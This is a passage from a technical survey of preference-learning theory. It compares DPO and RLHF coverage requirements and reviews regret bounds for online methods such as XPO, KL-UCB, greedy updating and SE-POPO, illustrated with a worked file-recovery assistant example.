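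RLHF avoids this by computing the penalty on responses that the policy itself generates, so any use of D incurs the penalty immediately. The argument takes two lines. The trained policy must score at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy does. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the reward can rise by at most $2R'$, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. RLHF therefore needs coverage only of policies inside that limit. The two guarantees are

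$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ and $C_{\text{loc}}$ are the global and local coefficients.

The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, but it can be just as large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the divergence is 20. A policy that always answers in style C has a divergence of only $\log 100 = 4.6$, well within the limit, so the local coefficient is 100, the same as the global one. The theorem separates the two methods on responses that the reference policy never gives, like D, but not on good responses that it gives rarely, like C. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded KL divergence can still allow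 exponentially large probability ratios.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues turned the analysis into a method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). Bose and colleagues later used the same name for a different method. Each training step of Song and colleagues' method computes the usual DPO loss on a batch of logged pairs. The current policy then generates new responses to the logged prompts, and the method uses them to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. It doesn't require labels for these responses or train a reward model.

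The experiments on summarising posts used Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. For general chat, the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained, and the model was tested on two standard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures length-corrected win rates, and MT-Bench scores answers over two turns.

| Measure | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
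| Summary win rate, 1.4B | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summary win rate, 2.8B | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| KL from reference, 2.8B | 0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The drop in KL divergence is what the theory predicts, but the gains in quality are less certain. For the smaller summariser, the 4-point gain is under two standard deviations across three training runs, and on MT-Bench HyPO only avoided the damage that DPO did. On summaries, HyPO still did worse than PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. In the conference version of the paper, Song and colleagues concede that coverage may not explain everything, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. HyPO would keep the file-recovery assistant away from D, but it could not show that users like C, because its fresh responses are not rated.

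### When the log need not contain the best response

So far we have treated each style as a separate option. If responses share features, ratings of one response also provide evidence about others. Suppose approval rises in a straight line with the amount of detail, and A, B and C have one, two and three units of detail. The developer can then predict C's approval rate as twice B's minus A's, or 0.70. The standard error of that prediction is 0.073, half that of the estimate from C's own ten ratings. But if users tire of long answers, the prediction will be wrong, even though its calculated standard error stays the same.

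Song and colleagues proved that, with a linear reward and a log that covers all the features, DPO can raise the probability of a best response missing from the log while lowering the probability of every logged response. In their simulation of 100 responses described by 16 features, with preferences on only half of the responses, both DPO and an RLHF-style method shifted probability toward the unseen best response. In a second simulation with 500 unrelated responses, DPO still shifted probability toward unseen responses, but the preferences gave no information about which of those were good.

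That means the logged data must cover the relevant features, which is a less demanding requirement but harder to check. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* expresses doubt that a fixed dataset can usually cover enough for the most capable models.

### Later replies

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Always answering in style C incurs a KL penalty of only $4.6\beta$, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The paper proposes a χ² penalty, which is essentially the average coverage coefficient, so the same policy incurs a penalty of $100\beta$. The resulting method, χPO, adds this penalty to DPO by replacing $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$. The number of samples it needs depends on the coverage of the target policy alone.

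The example comparing DPO and χPO has a safe action worth 0.5 that makes up half the log, and two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other 0. With constant probability, neither rare action appears in the log, so no method can tell which one is good. If the fitted reward model ranks them in the wrong order and the KL weight is small, DPO puts most of its probability on the worthless action. χPO gives that action very little probability, and its policy's value stays close to that of the safe action. RLHF with the same fitted rewards would reach the same policy as DPO, so it would fail here too.

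Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter model. At a standard setting, the two methods had similar win rates, 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes through the data, χPO had 48.0% and DPO had 38.0%. When the KL weight was also ten times smaller, χPO had 51.6% and DPO had 0.5%. So χPO mainly protects against overtraining. The best penalty weight depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues have no way to choose it from the data.

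They also found a limit that no penalty can remove. When preferences can form cycles, the goal is a von Neumann winner, a policy that at least matches every rival on average. A log can cover that policy well and still leave every algorithm with a constant error, however long the log is. The log also has to cover the rivals that the policy must match.

Whether explicit pessimism is necessary under a KL penalty depends on $\beta$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises the known results for the usual penalty. A learner without pessimism can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised objective using about $1/\varepsilon$ samples instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it needs either all-policy coverage or a number of samples that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. Pessimism removes the exponential growth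 and needs coverage of only one policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ for learning without pessimism over $H$ steps. For a single response, that is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. Coverage matters even with pessimism, because *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a lower bound on the error that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. For problems with several random steps, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed when $\beta$ is large.

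Kim and colleagues argue that coverage should not be treated as fixed. If training moves the file-recovery assistant to the penalised optimum, about 53 of its next 1,000 answers will be in style C instead of 10, and the coverage coefficient for always giving style C falls from 100 to 19. In their model, any learner restricted to the original log needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. Repeated on-policy DPO needs batches of about $C$ samples for a number of rounds that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, plus a term that does not depend on coverage. Both methods need about $C$ samples before they learn anything useful. The result assumes accurate preference labels and a linear model of the policy.

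A poor offline result can also come from the loss itself rather than from poor coverage. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if DPO or any of a broad family of similar losses improves the policy on prompts where the reference was bad, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on prompts where the reference was already ideal. More varied data would not fix this, so a developer should try another offline loss before collecting online feedback.

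### A check to run on the log

Before going online, a developer can test the log in an afternoon:

1. List the kinds of response that a good policy might give, including kinds that the log may lack. Expert answers and samples from a stronger model are good places to look.
2. Count the rated responses of each kind, separately for each main type of prompt. Unrated responses don't count.
3. Compare each count with $8 \log N$, where $N$ is the total number of ratings. This is the condition that Rashidinejad and colleagues place on their guarantee, rewritten as a count. For 1,000 ratings it is about 55.
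4. Pick the kind with the highest lower confidence limit. Then subtract its observed rate from the upper limit of every kind that failed step 3. The result is the largest gain that the log can't rule out.

| Style | Ratings | At least 55? | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | Yes | 0.47–0.53 |
| B | 190 | Yes | 0.53–0.67 |
| C | 10 | No | 0.42–0.98 |

B has the highest lower limit, but C, which has only ten ratings, could be better by as much as 0.38. Over 100,000 more answers, that difference could amount to up to 38,000 approvals. If C's upper limit had been below B's rate, the log would have been enough, and the developer could have trained offline with a pessimistic method. Passing step 3 is only a minimum requirement, because small differences between styles take far more than 55 ratings to detect.

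If the log fails the check, the developer may still not need online training. They can prompt the model for 90 more answers in style C and pay annotators to rate them, which cuts the standard error from 0.145 to 0.046. Kim and colleagues describe a systematic version of this, which draws half of the training pairs from a precomputed set of prompts and responses chosen to minimise the largest remaining uncertainty. In theory, their method needs only two rounds and no longer depends on the log's coverage, but computing the set currently requires a separate calculation for every prompt. Online updates are worthwhile when nobody can list the good responses in advance, because the check can't detect a style missing from both the log and the list.

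## What regret guarantees promise for online updates

When nobody can list the good responses in advance, the policy has to find them by trial, and people will read worse responses while it does. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on how much value they lose. Most bounds for online updates have the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\le\; c \times (\text{complexity of the model class}) \times f(T)$$

and hold with high probability, say 99%. The function $f$ gives the growth with the number of rounds $T$, and $c$ collects everything else, including the effect of the KL weight $\beta$.

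### How to read a bound

Regret bounds commonly grow as $\sqrt{T}$ or $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 after 10,000 rounds and $\log T$ is about 9. After 1,000,000 rounds, they are 1,000 and about 14. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per round, which is then 0.001 for $\sqrt{T}$ and about 0.000014 for $\log T$.

Constants can reverse this order. A bound of $1{,}000 \log T$ stays above $\sqrt{T}$ until about 390 million rounds. A bound can also be too large to be useful. Approval regret cannot exceed 1 per round, so over 10,000 rounds it is at most 10,000, and a bound of 50,000 approvals adds no information.

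The complexity term measures how much there is to learn. If the learner chooses among $N$ candidate reward functions, the bound usually contains $\log N$. Many bounds also contain the eluder dimension. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the number of surprises that new data can produce over $T$ rounds. A surprise is a prompt and response on which the candidate rewards disagree although they agree on all the earlier data. For $K$ unrelated answer styles, the eluder dimension is about $K \log T$.

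### Optimism

An optimistic learner scores each response at the top of its plausible range, whereas the pessimistic rule for offline training used the bottom. Trying a response with a high score either gives users a good response or produces feedback that lowers the score. In the file-recovery log, optimism favours style C from the start, because with ten ratings its approval rate could plausibly be as high as 0.98.

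Nobody can compute such a range for every response a language model might give. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect by adding one term to the DPO loss. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy answers a new prompt, and the reference policy gives a second answer, $\tilde{y}$.
2. A person or a model chooses the better answer, and the pair joins the data.
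3. The new policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})]\big)$$

The second sum is the DPO loss over all the pairs so far. The first sum, which is new, falls when the reference policy's answers become less probable. This creates optimism about answers the reference policy rarely gives. For example, with the approval rates as rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that correctly rates C at 0.7 gives it 5% of answers. A policy that rates C at 0.9 gives it 29%, and cuts A from 58% to 43%. Since A and B make up 99% of the reference policy's answers, the first sum is lower for the second policy. The objective favors that policy as long as the comparisons do not yet contradict its high rating of C.

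XPO's guarantee covers the best policy found in $T$ rounds, but the proof bounds the average over rounds, so it can be written as a bound on cumulative regret. Leaving out logarithms of $T$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\; T \log |\Pi|}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, which enters the bound exponentially, and $V_{\max}$ limits the magnitude of the rewards implied by a policy. The coverability coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest ratio between a candidate policy's probabilities and those of the best possible data distribution, which replaces the reference policy in this comparison. For three styles it is at most 3, because a log with equal shares of each style covers every policy to within a factor of 3. The real log has a coefficient of 100 for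 the policy that always gives style C. XPO's bound therefore does not get worse when the reference policy rarely gives the best style.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is how much the policy underestimates the best achievable value, and the added term keeps this small. The second is the error in the policy's implied rewards on its own new responses. XPO reduces this error only on old responses, but coverability limits how often the old responses can be uninformative about the new ones. Choosing $\alpha$ to balance the two parts gives the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

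### Which two responses to compare

A bonus for uncertainty helps only if the next comparison reduces that uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found that earlier optimistic methods can choose comparisons that don't. VPO, for example, draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the bonus mainly measures uncertainty about how a response compares with the good one. The two bad responses then look promising because nobody has compared them with the good one. VPO compares them with each other instead, which doesn't show how they rank against the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, its policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for $e^{1/\beta}/2$ rounds. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

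XPO avoids this problem by using a reference answer as the second response, but if that answer is very poor, almost anything beats it. Suppose the reference answer has a reward of 0 and two better answers have rewards of 4 and 6. They beat it 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart takes many comparisons against the reference answer. If they were compared directly, the answer with a reward of 6 would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that methods of this type can also waste a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range.

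They address this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and by measuring uncertainty relative to the current policy. The standard of comparison then improves along with the policy. They prove a regret bound that grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. This term approaches $\sqrt{T}$ as $\beta$ approaches 0. At a million rounds, it is about 1,390 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $\beta = 1$, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. However, the proof covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts.

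### From √T to log T

Zhao and colleagues use optimism too, but they get more out of the KL penalty. Their algorithm, KL-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), learns from ratings of single responses. It fits a reward $\hat{r}$ to the ratings by least squares, adds a bonus $b$ that shrinks as similar ratings accumulate, and sets the next policy to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\hat{r}(x,y) + b(x,y))/\beta}$$

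In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a version for $K$ separate arms. It adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log(TK/\delta)/n}$ after $n$ ratings and caps scores at 1. If a developer plans 10,000 rounds, accepts a 1% risk of error ($\delta = 0.01$) and starts the counts from the file-recovery log, the optimistic scores are 0.69 for A, 0.996 for B and 1 for C. At $\beta = 0.1$, the next policy gives B 79% of the time and C only 4%, because the reference policy rarely uses C. As A and B collect ratings, their bonuses shrink and C's share rises. If their bonuses disappeared while C's score stayed at 1, C's share would be 53%. In practice it would stop rising earlier, because C would also collect ratings and its own bonus would shrink.

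In the notation used here, Zhao and colleagues' bound is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) = O\!\left(\frac{d \,\log(N T/\delta)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension and $N$ the number of candidate reward functions. Earlier proofs discarded the KL terms and bounded regret by the sum of the bonuses. A bonus after $n$ ratings is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is about $2\sqrt{n}$. By keeping the KL terms, Zhao and colleagues could bound regret by the sum of the *squared* bonuses, divided by $\beta$. Those are about $1/n$, and $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ is about $\log n$.

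The squares appear because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum. If the developer overestimates B's approval rate by 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policy loses 0.0005 per round on the objective. Doubling the error to 0.04 raises the loss to 0.0020, four times as much. Optimism also simplifies the proof by making every error an overestimate. The terms that mix errors on different responses can then only lower the regret, so the proof can drop them.

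### Why this does not contradict the √T lower bound

A classical result is that no learner can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{KT}$ ordinary regret over $T$ rounds on every $K$-armed bandit. In the worst case, the best arm leads by only $\Delta \approx \sqrt{K/T}$, a gap that $T$ rounds are barely enough to detect. A learner that can't find the best arm loses $\Delta$ per round, or about $\sqrt{KT}$ in total.

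Under the KL penalty, the same undetected difference adds only about $\Delta^2/\beta$ to regret per round. At round $t$, the learner can't yet detect differences smaller than $\sqrt{K/t}$, so its regret grows by about $K/(\beta t)$. Summing over rounds gives $(K/\beta)\log T$. Ji and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better. They also showed that the rate changes when $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Above that level, KL-UCB's regret is at most about $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, and below it, at most about $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. The table shows the matching lower bounds for three arms, again without constants.

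| Rounds | No penalty, $\sqrt{KT}$ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 173 | 105 | 173 (the penalty is too weak to matter) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,732 | 243 | 1,052 |
| 100,000,000 | 17,321 | 382 | 2,433 |

So a smaller $\beta$ raises the constant and delays the slower growth. Ji and colleagues saw this in simulations with four arms and a million rounds. Without a penalty, worst-case regret grew like $\sqrt{T}$ after the first 100 rounds, but with a penalty its growth slowed over time, more so at larger $\beta$.

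The two bounds are compatible because the lower bound compares the learner with the best response, while the logarithmic bound compares it with the penalised optimum. The penalised optimum has zero KL-regularised regret, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it receives 152 fewer approvals per 1,000 file-recovery answers than the best response, as calculated earlier.

For a single best response $y^*$, the two kinds of regret are linked by

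$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) + \beta\, T \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)}$$

since always giving $y^*$ incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*))$ per round. Keeping the last term down to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ requires a $\beta$ of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is below Ji and colleagues' threshold, so the first term grows like $\sqrt{T}$ as well. A developer who quotes a logarithmic bound should therefore also report how many approvals the penalised optimum loses.

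### Greedy updating

A greedy learner fits a reward to the data, then chooses the policy that maximises that reward minus the penalty. The policy is still random, and "greedy" means only that the learner adds no bonus to its estimated reward. Most practical online training works this way.

Wu and colleagues proved that greedy updating also has logarithmic KL-regularised regret when the reference policy supplies the second response:

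$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) = O\big(e^{1/\beta}\, d \,\log(N T/\delta)\big)$$

The proof uses the fact that, under the penalised objective with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's. Responses from the reference policy therefore provide some evidence about every candidate policy, and the policy's own randomness provides the exploration. The result also holds for cyclic preferences, where the best earlier bound grew like $\sqrt{T}$.

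The drawback of the bound is its factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but 22,026 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound exceeds the most the learner could lose in 10,000 rounds. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six actions, greedy updating had only slightly more regret than optimism. But these simulations used $\beta = 1$, where the theory predicts little difference, so they don't test how the two methods compare under weak penalties.

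Xie and colleagues proved that methods without a bonus can perform poorly for a long time when the penalty is weak. In their example, there are two responses, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. This is consistent with a logarithmic bound, because the bound's constant can be large enough to cover a long failure at the start.

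The file-recovery example shows how this happens. Suppose that, by chance, C got only five approvals out of ten in the log, so the fitted rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the greedy policy gives C 0.75% of the time, or about 75 times in the next 10,000 answers, which is enough to start correcting the estimate. At $\beta = 0.01$, it gives C about once in 420,000 answers, although the true penalised optimum would give C 99.9% of the time.

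Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, would produce about 100 more answers in style C over 10,000 rounds at any value of $\beta$. This fix is easy to implement, but it works only because the reference policy gives C 1% of the time. If it gave C once in a million answers, 10,000 rounds would probably contain none, and the developer would need a bonus or some other source of responses.

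On-policy DPO has no bonus either, and the batch size Kim and colleagues require for it also depends on coverage. In the worst case, the batch size grows exponentially with the distance between the reference policy and the target. Greedy updating is therefore a reasonable default when the penalty is strong relative to the differences in reward, or when the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often.

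### Counting only the top-ranked response

Greedy methods often do better than their bounds suggest. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) attributes this partly to what KL-regularised regret measures. It falls to zero only when every probability in the policy is right. Kang instead studies temperature-zero regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_0(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, r(x, y^*_x) - r(x, \hat{y}_t(x)) \,\big]$$

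Here $y^*_x$ is the best response to $x$, and $\hat{y}_t(x)$ is the response with the highest current fitted reward. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its output, and at zero the model always picks the top option. If the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.63, this regret is already zero, because C is the best response and has the highest fitted reward.

Kang proved that greedy updating has bounded temperature-zero regret, so total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. The proof mainly requires that, under every reward function considered, the best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. A fitted reward that ranks the wrong response first must then differ from the true reward by at least a fixed amount, so it predicts people's choices measurably worse. The chance that such a reward still fits the data best after $t$ rounds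 shrinks exponentially with $t$, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite. The same argument shows that, with logged data from the reference policy, the expected loss of the top-ranked response shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

In Kang's simulation, with six actions and $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, the regret per round was close to zero before round 100. Kang had searched for a problem with a clear margin and accepted the 47th problem considered. Kang notes that the simulation did not meet every condition of the theorem, because the candidate rewards included one that ranks all actions equally.

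The bound on regret can be large. For pairwise comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, Kang's formula for the bound contains the factor $e^{8/\beta}$, which is more than $10^{34}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The version for logged data does not contain this factor.

Temperature-zero regret also doesn't measure the quality of the responses people see during training, which still come from the random policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, users of the file-recovery assistant would still get styles A and B in about 95% of answers after this regret had stopped growing. The measure suits a developer who will later use the reward model to choose among several candidate answers, though the top-ranked candidate may not be the top-ranked answer overall. The margin is also hard to interpret for text, because two answers that differ by one comma have almost the same reward. Kang suggests reading the margin as a condition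 on responses that users can tell apart.

### When users need to differ

Differences between users can help a learner that keeps track of who gave each rating. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, assumes that all users share one set of response features but weigh them differently. User $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^{\top} \phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ lists the features and $\lambda_i$ holds that user's weights. The learner has to estimate both. Feedback reveals an error in the features only if some user gives weight to the combination of features that the error affects.

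Kang's user-diversity condition requires the users' weights, taken together, to expose every error in the features that could change someone's best response. If it holds, along with the margin and the other conditions, greedy updating has bounded temperature-zero regret. If the diversity condition fails, every learner whose policy stays within a fixed ratio of the reference policy has worst-case regret that grows at least as fast as $\log T$.

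A simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary, is whether the average of $\lambda_i \lambda_i^{\top}$ over users has full rank. Suppose the two features are depth and speed. If half the users are beginners with weights (1, 0.2) and half are experts with weights (0.2, 1), the average matrix has eigenvalues 0.72 and 0.32, so it passes. If all users are beginners, the eigenvalues are 1.04 and 0, so it fails. A pilot with one type of user can therefore leave the learner unable to correct some errors, however much feedback it collects. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights before running the test.

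The theorem shows that regret keeps growing without diversity, but the growth can be tiny. With a margin of 0.1, a largest possible gap of 0.2 and a smallest nonzero regret of 0.05, Kang's lower bound on regret after a million rounds is 0.04 approvals. In Kang's simulation of ten users with diverse weights, regret levelled off within 200,000 rounds for all three values of $\beta$, with one run per value.

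### Comparing the bounds

The bounds below all use $\beta$ for the KL weight and leave out constants. XPO's row also omits logarithms of $T$ and the factor for the reward range.

| Source | Rule | Feedback | Regret compared with | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Optimism through the DPO loss | Comparisons | Penalised optimum | $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T \log\lvert\Pi\rvert}$ |
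| Li and Yan | Optimism relative to the latest policy | Comparisons | Penalised optimum | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | Optimism with a KL penalty | Ratings | Penalised optimum | $(d/\beta)\log(NT)$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Greedy | Comparisons | Penalised optimum | $e^{1/\beta}\, d\log(NT)$ |
| Kang, greedy alignment | Greedy, with a margin | Comparisons | Best response, counting only the top-ranked one | Bounded |

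A lower growth rate in this table doesn't necessarily mean a method is better, because the results use different measures of regret and different assumptions. Xie and colleagues expect a tighter analysis of their method to be possible when $\beta$ is large.

### Assumptions that large models do not meet

All these proofs assume that the true reward, or the best policy, is among the candidates. But a language model's reward network only approximates the true reward, and people's preferences may not follow any single reward. Kim and colleagues note that their results then include an extra error term. If that error adds 0.001 to the regret each round, it adds 1,000 over a million rounds. That equals $\sqrt{T}$ and is about 70 times $\log T$, so the choice between the two rates would hardly matter.

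Model size is another obstacle. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so a direct count gives $\log N \approx 11$ billion. The effective number is surely smaller, since many settings behave alike, but nobody knows by how much. Until someone finds out, developers can't use these bounds to calculate how many rounds a large model needs.

The proofs also assume exact optimisation, meaning that XPO and the greedy methods find the best fit to all the data after every round, whereas real training takes a limited number of gradient steps. Xie and colleagues note that XPO's added term makes its objective non-convex even for simple policies, and they expect optimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks. Their guarantee covers small values of $\beta$, where exploration matters most, but training may not find the policy it describes. Updating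 in batches is less of a concern, because they say XPO's guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer updates.

Finally, the prompts must keep coming from one distribution, and users' tastes must stay the same. Suppose a greedy learner without a KL penalty has 10,000 ratings of C averaging 70%, and then the approval rates of A and C swap. C's average takes another 10,000 answers to fall to B's 60%, and each of those answers loses 0.20 approvals compared with A. The total loss of 2,000 approvals is twice $\sqrt{T}$ for a million rounds, and none of the bounds above allows for it.

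## The cost of the first rounds

A bound that grows like $\log T$ can still allow heavy losses at the start, because the growth rate describes only what happens after many rounds. Concern about the early rounds can refer to three different things. Users may get worse responses while the policy learns. For example, if an assistant tries each file-recovery style 200 times over 600 rounds, its users give 60 fewer approvals than if they had always got style C. The developer may also have to collect labels before the policy improves, such as the 600 ratings from those trials. Finally, the bound may contain a constant so large that it gives no useful limit until $T$ is enormous. A large constant doesn't necessarily mean large losses, because an upper bound can be far above the actual loss.

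### Constants that outlast any realistic run

For a greedy learner that gets ratings between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues proved

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) = O\!\left(\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound has no eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible models, but it has a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ instead. Two policies that are each optimal for some possible reward function can differ by that factor in how often they give a response. An early policy may therefore have produced very little of the data that a later one needs.

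The table uses $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$ and omits the constant hidden in the $O$. Its last column shows when the bound first falls below an average regret of 1 per round and so becomes informative.

| β | $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ | Rounds until the bound averages 1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 24,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 5.8 trillion |

Optimism has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak. The bound for KL-UCB has the eluder dimension $d$ where the greedy bound has $e^{2/\beta}\log T$. Over a million rounds, the greedy bound is lower if $d$ exceeds about 100 at $\beta = 1$, or nearly 7 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the greedy bound of Wu and colleagues multiplies $d$ by $(4/\beta)e^{2/\beta+1}$, a factor of 80 at $\beta = 1$ and about 50 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

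Developers often use even weaker penalties. Li and Yan note that the best KL weight reported for InstructGPT was between 0.01 and 0.02. At $\beta = 0.02$, $e^{2/\beta}$ is about $10^{43}$. The comparison is rough because InstructGPT's rewards were on a different scale, but constants of this size are too large to be useful for planning a run.

### Comparisons that one response nearly always wins

A second exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. A comparison provides the least information when one response nearly always wins, because the win probability then barely changes with the reward gap $z$. The rate of change is the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The last column below shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to measure the gap to within 1, with 95% confidence.

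| Reward gap | The better response loses | Slope | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 time in 150 | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 1 time in 22,000 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor in earlier bounds to this slope. The proofs of those bounds cap the error in predicted preferences, then divide by the slope to cap the error in rewards. In the worst case the slope is about $e^{-R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, so the division multiplies the cap by about $e^{R_{\max}}$.

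This hardly matters for styles A, B and C if their approval rates serve as rewards, because the gaps are at most 0.2 and the slope stays close to 0.25. But $R_{\max}$ covers every response the model might give, including nonsense. Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with one correct answer, where the correct response wins almost every comparison.

The problem is partly real and partly a product of the proofs. Li and Yan's lower bound for methods that always compare against the reference policy applies for up to $e^{R_{\max}}/2$ rounds, provided the reference gives the good responses rarely enough. At $R_{\max} = 10$, that is about 11,000 rounds. The theorem guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per round, or 110 in total, and only with probability 1/64. So the learner can be stuck for exponentially long, but this theorem doesn't show that it loses much during that time.

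### How SE-POPO removes the exponential

Chen and colleagues avoid the flat part of the sigmoid by improving the response that the policy competes against. Their method, SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), runs in intervals:

1. A fixed policy called the sampler supplies the second response throughout an interval. The first sampler is the reference policy.
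2. In each round, the current policy and the sampler answer the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better answer. The policy then trains on the DPO loss plus a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler.
3. At the end of the interval, a random mixture of that interval's policies becomes the next sampler.
4. The method repeats this for about $R_{\max}$ intervals.

Because the bonus concerns win rates, the proof can bound the regret within an interval in win probability, without dividing by a small slope. That regret grows like $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the number of features, plus a term proportional to $\beta$. To convert it into reward, Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy's response $y$ exceeds the sampler's response $y'$ by at most 1 in reward, then

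$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Here $y^*$ is the best response. The factor is now proportional to $R_{\max}$, because $y$ and $y'$ are close enough that their comparison falls on the steep part of the curve.

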